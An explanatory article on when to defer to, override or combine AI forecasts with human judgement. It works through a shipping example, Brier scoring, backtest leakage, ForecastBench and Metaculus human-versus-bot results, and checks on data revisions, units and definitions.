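# Combining human judgement with AI in forecasting: when to rely on the model and when to overrule it

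## What a forecaster with a model has to decide

A forecast is an estimate of how likely a future event is or how large a quantity will be. People have always made judgemental forecasts by weighing the evidence in their heads, and for decades organisations have also used formulas and computer programs to forecast weather, sales, elections and interest rates. According to *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, most forecasts in practice start as software output, which people then very often adjust. These adjustments sometimes improve the forecast and sometimes make it worse. In the last few years, the software has sometimes been a language model that researches a question and gives a probability with reasons.

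Suppose a manufacturer is waiting for a container of parts due in port by the end of the month. The company's model gives a 70% chance that it arrives on time. The logistics manager, who has worked this route for fifteen years, puts the chance at 40%. Flying in replacement parts would cost $40,000, a stopped production line would cost $100,000, and the airline needs an answer today. If the model is right, waiting has an expected cost of $30,000 (a 30% chance of losing $100,000), so the company should wait. If the manager is right, the expected cost is $60,000, and the company should book the flight. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of on-time arrival is above 60%, and the two forecasts fall on either side of that threshold. Nobody can tell from the two numbers alone which forecast is better, so the company should first look at what went into each.

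### What the model takes in

The model might be a statistical formula, such as a regression that turns the month, the port of departure and the carrier's past delays into a probability. Somebody chose those inputs, and anyone can look up how much each one counts, but the formula ignores everything else. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives the example of a business that predicts a property's price from comparable properties and market trends. If the news reports that a nearby building's foundation is shifting and the building is slowly tilting, any reader can guess how that affects the price, but the formula has no input for it. Such gaps need not be permanent. Forecasters often justify their adjustments by saying that the software ignores promotions, but *Human judgment* argues that companies can measure discounts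 and advertising, and that good models now include them.

A machine-learning system also works from recorded data, but it derives the relationships from a large stock of past cases instead of having people set them by hand. Weather forecasting is a well-studied example. For half a century, forecasts came from programs that solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Since 2022, systems trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten those programs on most of the main accuracy scores. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that one such system, GraphCast, did better than the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

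A trained model's weak point is a case unlike those in its training data. For the western United States, one of the reviewed studies found that trained models beat the physics-based ones on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well. Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models are still better for record-breaking weather in general, though they describe the evidence as narrow and it is disputed. Their formal review left out preprints, and two papers from October 2026, *Beyond the record* (2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), report the opposite for systems that forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one. The paper on heat finds that any trouble trained systems have extrapolating does not currently make their forecasts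 of record heat worse than those of the physics-based system, but it does not rule out such trouble. An unprecedented case is therefore a good reason to examine a forecast more closely, but it does not prove that the forecast is wrong.

A language-model forecaster takes in text. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes it as a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process. In the system that Alur and colleagues built, several copies of a model search the news independently, a supervising copy looks into their disagreements, and a statistical correction adjusts the final number. A system like this can handle the tilting building, but it has other limits. Anything that happens after a model's training ends (31 May 2024 for o3, a model that Alur and colleagues tested) has to come in through search,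 which can miss things. Some data sit behind paywalls; Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a British start-up, Mantic, that feeds its system datasets which the big public models cannot easily reach. A model can also give quite different numbers for the same question on different runs, so Alur and colleagues run it many times.

A search also cannot turn up information that nobody has written down. If a port agent told the manager by telephone this morning that the crane drivers are about to walk out, the 70% does not reflect it. Still, she should not dismiss the number on principle. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters led the best bots in a 2026 contest on general questions, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant.

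### Defer, override or combine

The company can defer to the model and plan on 70%, regardless of the manager's view. The manager can override the model because of something she believes about this shipment, either replacing the 70% with her 40% or lowering it to 50%. Or the company can combine the two forecasts by a rule fixed beforehand. Equal weights give 55%, and the company books the flight. Putting two-thirds of the weight on the model gives 60%, which is exactly break-even.

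An override and a combination can produce the same forecast, but they differ in when somebody decides how much the human view should count. In an override, the manager decides each time, with the model's forecast in front of her. In a combination, the company decides once, and that rule then applies no matter how certain the manager feels. Some arrangements fall in between. *Human judgment* describes one from retail in which forecasters only flag that a special event, such as a promotion, is coming, and an algorithm estimates the size of the effect.

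Whether to use the model's forecast or the manager's depends on which is more accurate, but whether to combine them is a separate question. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) illustrates this with a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In its example, the market puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 70% and a language model puts it at 55%. The paper defines "replacement advantage" as the accuracy gained by using the model instead of the market, and "combination value" as the accuracy gained by using both. A model can be less accurate than the market and still have combination value if its disagreements with the market are correlated with the market's errors. Likewise, evidence that the manager is a worse forecaster than the model would not by itself be a reason to ignore her.

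Company policies and regulations often ask for "a human in the loop" without settling any of these decisions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition, which requires "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and call it so vague that it is practically meaningless. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, stress that regulators might expect that human to play many different roles.

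*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes between a gate, a person without whose action the process produces no decision, and a switch, a person who can stop or change a decision that otherwise goes ahead. If the 70% enters the production plan only after the manager signs it off, she is a gate. If it enters automatically unless she objects, she is a switch. This distinction does not settle how the forecast is used, because a gate can defer by signing every forecast unread or override by changing the forecast before she signs. She is a gate too when the two forecasts are combined in a weighted average, which cannot be calculated without her 40%. Baum and Laux also ask whether the person formed a judgement independently of the system or through it. This matters here because her 40% is a second opinion if she wrote it down before seeing the model's forecast, but partly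 a reaction to that forecast if she arrived at it afterwards.

### Scoring a probability

To choose on evidence, the company needs a way to score forecasts that are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the ship arrives on time and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

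Now suppose that 70% is exactly the right probability. The forecaster who states it can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which looks like a poor reward for being right, barely better than the 0.25 for a shrug. But no other number would do better. If *p* is the true chance and *f* the forecast, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term depends only on the event, so no choice of *f* can remove it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or playing safe. Here is how the three candidate forecasts for the ship score under each outcome, and on average depending on who had the right probability.

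| Forecast | Ship on time | Ship late | Expected, if the true chance is 70% | Expected, if the true chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Manager, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Equal-weight average, 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

Choosing the wrong forecaster worsens the score by 0.09. The average never has the best expected score of the three, but it is only about 0.02 worse than whichever forecaster was right. That small gap is much of the reason to use the average when nobody knows which forecaster is right.

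Scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions. The system that Alur and colleagues built scored 0.1076 on 498 questions from a public benchmark and 0.1258 on a set they consider much harder, drawn from busy prediction markets. A manager who handles only the difficult shipments can have a worse score than a model that handles every shipment, even if she is the better forecaster.

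A forecaster is well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model gives each of a hundred shipments a 70% chance of arriving on time and 71 do, it is well calibrated at that level. If 88 do, its forecasts were too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to make this error, often giving about 60% to an event whose true probability is about 85%. They correct for it with a statistical step that moves the forecasts away from 50%. Forecasts also need to distinguish one case from another. On a route where 65% of ships arrive on time, a forecaster who says 65% for every ship is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which ships are more likely to be late.

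That 65% is a base rate, the frequency of an event in comparable past cases, and it depends on which cases are counted as comparable. Say 130 of the last 200 sailings on the route arrived on time, but only 9 of the 20 that left in December did, which is 45%. If this is a December sailing, the model may have started near 65% and the manager near 45%. In that case, their forecasts differ because they use different past sailings for comparison.

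A backtest tries a forecasting method on past questions that already have answers. The company could give the model only what was on file on 1 March last year, ask it to forecast that month's arrivals and score the result. Repeating this with other past questions could produce hundreds of scored forecasts in an afternoon. The manager cannot be tested this way because she remembers what happened in March.

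A backtest can be contaminated by information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues describe a test question on whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024, for which the model was supposed to use only information available in July. A search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article that states the outcome, even if the search tool is instructed to exclude anything newer. Statistical agencies also revise their figures, so Tiwari and colleagues used the version of each American economic series that was available on the forecast date. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the outcomes were absent from their language models' training data. Forecasts recorded before the event do not have this problem, so they deserve more trust than the same number of backtested forecasts.

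### Why one outcome settles so little

Suppose the manager overrides the model, the company books the flight, and the ship arrives four days late. That is some evidence for her forecast over the model's, though less than it will feel like. Her forecast put the chance of lateness at 60% and the model's put it at 30%, so the late arrival was twice as probable under hers. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour her by two to one. If the next ship arrived on time after the same pair of forecasts, that would cancel nearly all of the evidence.

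Such evidence builds up slowly in election forecasting. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, compare a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead (0.75 × 0.5, the chance that the forecaster is right and the pundit is wrong). It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of leading. Predicting each state separately adds less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because errors within one election tend to go the same way. For the same reason, forecasts for fifty containers on one delayed ship provide much closer to one independent test than fifty.

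A single result can still be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. On the morning of the 2016 election, four well-known forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 72%, 91%, 98% and 99% chance of winning, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017), which also criticises the habit, common even among statisticians, of judging an analysis by its result. Clinton lost. An event with a 28% chance happens more than one time in four, so her loss is only weak evidence against the 72% forecast, but it is strong evidence against the 99% forecast. *election forecasting*, a commentary by an election forecaster, likewise argues that past results can weed out wildly overconfident forecasts, but that separating the reasonable ones could take hundreds of years of elections.

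People still judge decisions by their results. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) asked 692 people to rate a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of those who have it. Everyone read the same facts, but some learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. Those who learned that it had succeeded rated the decision clearly higher, and the gap persisted among participants who said the outcome should not count. A company that reviews its overrides one at a time, knowing the outcomes, should expect to make the same mistake.

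The company therefore has to start well before the model and the person disagree, by comparing their track records on the same questions. It then examines the data behind the forecast and, for a language model, whether a fluent answer rests on any knowledge. After that it can decide which reasons justify an override and what rule should combine the forecasts, allowing for how people react to a model's number. It then records how accurate the forecasts are over many cases and revises the rule.

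## Comparing the track records of models and people

The company with the late container had to choose between two forecasts on the day the airline wanted an answer. It would do better to choose a default forecaster in advance, either a person or a model, and use that forecaster's number for this class of question unless somebody has a good reason to change it. The natural choice is whichever has been more accurate so far, but a comparison of track records can easily be biased towards one side.

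The model and the manager should forecast the same shipments, since scores from different questions are not comparable. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) decline to rank systems across papers. They cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which did not describe the scaffold around the model.

The model and the manager should also forecast on the same day. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compares crowd prices ten days apart on 3,175 questions from prediction platforms. The average Brier score fell from 0.0843 to 0.0767, a 9% improvement with no gain in skill. If the manager gives her number a week after the model ran, part of her advantage comes from the later date. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which sets expert, community and AI probabilities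 side by side, warns readers that the dates differ.

Whether the manager and the model should have the same information depends on what the company wants to learn. If both see only the shipping file, the comparison shows which of them weighs the evidence better. If the manager can also phone the port and the model can also search the web, the comparison shows which forecast to use in practice. It is worth running both versions, because if the manager wins only when she can phone the port, her advantage lies in her contacts, and the company could give the model the information they provide.

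Finally, both should write their forecasts down before anyone knows the outcome, because a backtest can leak the answer to the model.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which trained professionals and a formula predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades, prisoners' reoffending and psychiatric patients' recovery. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better. In one study, college counsellors who had test scores, school records and an interview with each student predicted first-year grades no better than a formula that used only the student's rank at school and an aptitude score.

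*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts clearly won in 6% to 16%. The pattern was the same for experienced and inexperienced judges, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviews. Many of the comparisons were close to ties, but a tie still favours making the formula the default, because it costs almost nothing to run.

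Even crude formulas can predict better than people. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) looked at rules that add up a few facts about a case without using statistics to find the best weights. In one example, judges predicted the grades of graduate students in psychology from ten facts about each student. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades (1 would be perfect), while a rule that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60.

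Formulas do better partly because they are consistent. A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a person's answer also varies with fatigue, mood and the previous case. In Dawes's data, a formula fitted to imitate each judge's own predictions reached 0.50, which was better than the judges themselves. But random weights with the correct signs did just as well, at 0.51. The judges' useful knowledge was therefore mostly about which facts matter and in which direction, and they lost accuracy when they combined the facts in their heads.

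The shipping company could build a rule like this in an afternoon, giving one point each for a December sailing, a slow carrier and a congested port. It would be a sensible minimum for both the manager and any expensive model to beat.

These results come from repeated cases. The records described each past student or patient by the same few facts and included the outcome. Container arrivals can be recorded in the same way, but whether a new government will close a particular port is a one-off question. For such questions, there was no serious alternative to judgemental forecasts until language models could process news reports.

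### Language models against superforecasters

The most prominent test of language models on such questions is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated data on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. The other half are "market questions" from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and they more often concern one-off events.

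In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI had done before. On dataset questions AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and by July a preliminary table ranked 17 entries above them.

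The claim of parity rests on significance tests. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either, because noisy data can give high p-values even when there is a real difference. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that the comparison with its human forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

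That last caveat is the serious one. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters answered the questions once, on 21 July 2024, and that the AI systems' market questions do not overlap with theirs. The institute connects the two through the market. It takes a forecaster's average Brier score and subtracts the score that the market price earned on the same questions. It then turns the difference, *d*, into an index:

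index = 100 × (1 − √(*C* + *d*))

*C* is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. On the superforecasters' 57 settled market questions, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their *d* is −0.0173 and their index is 75.6. Cassi's best entry had a *d* of −0.0220 and an index of 76.6.

Comparing index scores from different dates can be misleading. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their two-year-old forecasts were unchanged. The questions in the pool had become harder for the market, which raised *C* in the formula and lowered everyone's index. Anyone who compares a human score from April with an AI score from August will therefore underestimate the AI.

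Good Judgment, a company with a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, replied later in July with *Not So Fast*. The reply objects that the models keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from 2024. It adds that those human forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their numbers, and that a randomised trial found that teams beat individuals.

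These objections are fair if the claim is that AI matches superforecasters at their best. But the comparison is also unfair to AI, as a reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future*. The human benchmark is the median of a crowd's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than any particular member's. It is therefore harder to beat than a typical superforecaster and probably easier to beat than a team that discusses its forecasts.

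The difference in questions may matter less than it seems. Dominus checked whether the 57 market questions happened to suit the superforecasters and found that correcting for the mix of questions changed *d* only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This kind of correction can't show how well the same people would forecast today.

Some superforecasters were sceptical of the benchmark before the announcement. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes their comments from a survey the institute published in February 2026. One pointed out that with enough AI entries, some entry would eventually pass the human mark by chance. That is a good reason to distrust a single leading entry. The objection is weaker when 17 entries have passed the mark, though they are not 17 independent successes, since the top three came from one company.

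The Forecasting Research Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old human forecasts with current ones. Good Judgment expects the new forecasts to become outdated too if the format stays the same.

### The price that everyone saw

On market questions, the humans and most of the AI systems saw the platform's price from ten days before the forecasts were due. A forecaster can score well on these questions by repeating that price. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

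Dominus therefore compared the entries with the market itself. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of the 527 entries with enough settled questions did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better. The correction is necessary because some of 527 entries will look good by luck. Without it, two appear to beat the market, Cassi's entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the test, so they can arguably be judged without the correction, but the evidence that they are better than the market is still weak.

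Dominus describes this as losing to the price that the forecasters "were handed", which slightly overstates the result. The test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later than the one in the prompt. A fairer benchmark is the index a forecaster would get by copying the older price, 70.9 according to Dominus. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries, or about three-quarters, scored no higher than that and would have done at least as well by copying the price in the prompt.

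The institute also runs its own simple models on the same questions, with and without showing them the price. Without it, their median index was 51.5, barely above the 50 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. With it, their median was 68.1, still below the score for copying the price. These models lack the elaborate research process of a system like Cassi's, but many people also use a chatbot without one.

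The *Financial Times* ran a related test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, which Good Judgment summarises. An AI system matched the market in a backtest but did not beat it, and according to its own explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In its example from September 2025, they put a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one such success is weak evidence of skill. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.0064 better, and they would have received the worst possible score if there had been no cut.

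Where an active market already prices an event, the market price should be the default forecast. A person or model has to beat that price to justify replacing it, and very few entries on ForecastBench have come close.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the method for the spring 2026 season. Ten professionals, chosen by Metaculus for their past accuracy, forecast 99 questions that the bots also received. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the bot team by their results on other questions, so a bot could not be selected because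 it got lucky on these 99.

On yes-or-no questions each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' score on a question is

100 × ln(*b* / *h*)

where *b* is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and *h* is the probability that the humans gave to it. If the professionals said 70% and the bots 60%, the score is about −15. Zero means a tie. The third column below translates each season's average into probabilities.

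| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' forecast if professionals gave 70% to what happened | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

The bots showed no sign of catching up with the professionals in the first four seasons, but nearly the whole gap closed between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Good Judgment's reply in July 2026 still cited Metaculus for the statement that professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". That was a fair description of 2025 but is now out of date.

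The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, so it gives no evidence that the professionals were better. It also does not show that the teams were equal, because a difference of 0.26 with that p-value implies a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. Either side could have had a modest lead. The data do not show whether the bots improved between spring and summer, because the change has a p-value of 0.784.

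The averages don't show how much the results varied by question and by bot. In spring, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on numerical ones, though Wilson warns against relying much on such small samples. The result also depends on choosing the right bots. Wilson reports that in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, and that four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

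Good human results in 2026 may partly reflect research done by AI, and the same people might not do as well without it. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, from the newsletter Telling the Future, says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Its writer, who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks an agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

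### What it means to win a tournament

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in the seasonal tournament, which is open to both people and machines. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In the previous cup, according to Alexander, humans took the top two places and Preseen's AI came third.

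The cup ranks only the forecasters who choose to enter, and Hindustan Times notes that the humans among them are not necessarily the world's best. Each season has only about fifty questions, so if several hundred equally skilled forecasters entered, one would win by luck and look brilliant. Luck is a less likely explanation for three AIs in the top five than for one in first place, but all three answered the same questions and could have benefited from the same surprises. The scoring also rewards entrants who are closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such results to exhibition matches.

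The cup's results show that bots can compete with keen human forecasters over a season, but a company buying a forecasting system can't tell from them which bot will win the next one. ForecastBench tests whether one system's score is distinguishable from the median of a group of elite forecasters, after adjusting for the different questions they answered. Metaculus's professional series compares a group of good bots with a group of good humans on the same questions. This is the best evidence of how AI forecasters perform as a group, but a company with a single subscription has only one bot. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while the bot team scored −1.25.

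None of these comparisons includes a specialist such as a logistics manager with fifteen years on one route. Superforecasters and Metaculus professionals are mostly generalists who have proved their accuracy over many questions. The manager may know her subject far better than they do, but unless somebody has scored her forecasts, she has no record to compare with theirs. An AI's tie with the professionals does not show that it would beat her on her own route, but she should not assume that she is a better forecaster than the AI on general questions outside her speciality.

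### Choosing a default for a particular kind of question

How far these results carry over depends first on how much usable data there is. For an event with hundreds of recorded past cases, such as a container arriving on time, the older research supports using a formula or a trained model. A language model is not necessarily more accurate than either. Xu and colleagues say that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate series of numbers more accurately than specialised models. They also cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems either improved accuracy or left it unchanged. The AI systems that rank above superforecasters on dataset questions have not beaten the best specialised model for each series.

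If nobody has built such a model, a good language-model forecaster is a reasonable default for data-rich questions, because it has matched superforecasters on them and is much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs over $10,000 and takes up to a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. When accuracy is about equal, cost can be the deciding factor, as it could between Meehl's formulas and his clinicians.

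For unusual events, the company should first look for an active market. If there is none, the Metaculus results support using one or preferably several research systems with a good live record on other questions, but not asking an ordinary chatbot for a number.

The evidence is thinner when the relevant facts are sparse and local, as in a dispute inside a foreign ministry. Many forecasters in the institute's survey thought that AI struggled there, and Good Judgment says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients. But the survey comments are opinions that predate the summer results, and Good Judgment admits that its sample is small. For now, a specialist with a scored record in the field can reasonably remain the default. The case for deferring to a specialist is weaker if they have only a reputation, and the company should then start recording both their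 forecasts and the model's.

The form of the question can be novel too, as when a company asks how likely a delay is *if* it switches carriers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told the blog that they expected gradual improvement, but the institute's new benchmark for such questions was still months away. Even an excellent general record is also a poor guide to how well a forecaster will predict the progress of AI itself, because top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year.

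A track record at one time horizon may not hold at another. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had settled, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen about as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. AI has no comparable live record over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an edge at that range, but he says good AI forecasters have not been around long enough for a rigorous test.

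When a container is due within a month on a route with records of 200 recent sailings, the company should normally default to its own statistical model to forecast the arrival. If crane drivers are threatening to strike, those sailings are a much poorer guide, and so is the model's track record on them.

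## Checking the data behind a forecast

A forecaster with an excellent track record still gives a bad forecast if one of the numbers behind it is wrong. Before the company weighs its manager's opinion against the model's, somebody should check the data that each of them used. It makes sense to start with who measured what, then check the units and definition, the date, and which cases are missing. These checks establish what a number means. Without knowing that, it is hard to check the forecast as a whole, which involves asking whether the past period resembles the present one and whether the question is still open. The check on whether the question is still open comes last because the answer can change during the other checks.

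### A first count of 940

Suppose the port where the company's containers arrive will impose a surcharge in January if it had more than 1,000 ship arrivals between July and September. In October the port authority publishes a count of 940, and it will publish the final figure in December. The surcharge would cost the company $50,000. Bringing January's shipments forward would avoid it but cost $20,000, so that is worth doing if the chance of a surcharge is above 40%.

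Suppose someone takes 940 as the best estimate of the final number of arrivals, with a standard deviation of 4%, or 0.04 × 940 = 37.6 arrivals. If the errors are normally distributed, the threshold of 1,000 is (1,000 − 940) / 37.6 = 1.6 standard deviations above the estimate. The chance of passing it is about 6%, so the company does nothing.

But shipping agents file some of their forms late. The manager finds that in earlier quarters the final figure was on average 8% higher than the first count. The best estimate is therefore 940 × 1.08 = 1,015.2, which is past the threshold. With the same standard deviation of 37.6, the threshold is now 0.4 standard deviations below the estimate. The chance of passing it is about 66%, so the company should move its shipments.

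The count and the arithmetic behind the 6% were correct, but it was a mistake to treat a first release as a final figure. If the right probability is 66%, stating 6% adds (0.06 − 0.66)² = 0.36 to the expected Brier score, four times the penalty for trusting the wrong forecaster about the late container.

### Who measured what

The port's figure comes from forms that agents file, so it counts arrivals rather than ships. A single ferry that docks every day adds about ninety to the figure each quarter. This is harmless if the surcharge also depends on arrivals, but misleading if the manager wants to know how crowded the port will be with container ships. A forecast that fails this check may accurately predict a different quantity from the one its user needs.

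Epic, which supplies American hospitals with software for patient records, built a model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

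In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that the two analyses defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic therefore had not necessarily miscalculated anything. It relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not very meaningful clinically. A billing code shows what a hospital charged for, but a doctor needs to know when a patient starts to deteriorate, and a model can be much better at predicting the code than the deterioration.

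Epic has since replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the second version, released in November 2022, is trained on each hospital's own data and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These were different hospitals from the one in Michigan, so the higher AUCs don't show how much the new definition helped.

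Even the new version raises many false alarms, which a high AUC can hide. If seven of 100 patients have sepsis, a model that flags 80% of those seven and 15% of the others raises about 20 alerts, of which only about six are right. Anyone who reads a vendor's accuracy figure should therefore also ask what it measures.

### Units and definitions

A typical unit error makes a forecast wrong by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand, because somebody read thousands as single units or a percentage as a fraction. The result usually lies far outside every earlier value, so a range check will catch it. Smaller errors are more dangerous because the forecast still looks plausible. For example, ports often count containers in "twenty-foot equivalent units", and a forty-foot container counts as two. Confusing the number of containers with the number of units may make a forecast wrong by 60% or 70%.

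The developer of nostreambot, one of the best open-source entries in Metaculus's bot tournaments, lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit error. Metaculus scores bots against one another on a logarithmic scale, where losing 80 points means giving the actual outcome less than half the probability that a typical competitor gave it. Averaged over a season of 99 questions, that is a loss of 0.8 points per question. For comparison, the professionals' lead over the bot team in spring 2026 was 1.25 points per question, on a slightly different score.

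Definitions cause similar trouble. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* collects anonymous answers from 37 developers who took part in that season's tournament. Many could not test their conclusions properly, but they knew their own worst mistakes. One reports that the bot made the same silly assumption about a question's rules in all of its supposedly separate forecasts. Running a model many times and averaging the answers reduces random errors but does not correct a misreading that all the runs share.

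In the port example, the definition that matters most is in the surcharge rule. If the rule refers to the first published count, which was 940, the chance of a surcharge is already zero. Somebody has to read the rule, because the 6% and 66% estimates both depend on it referring to the final figure.

### Dates and data vintages

A data vintage is a series as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. The manager could work out the 8% only because she had the first counts for earlier quarters as well as the final ones. Many databases overwrite the old number when a new one arrives, so users can't see the revisions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from finance. In 2002 the energy company Enron made large changes to its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many data providers no longer show the original values.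 A backtest that uses the corrected earnings gives the model information that no investor had at the time.

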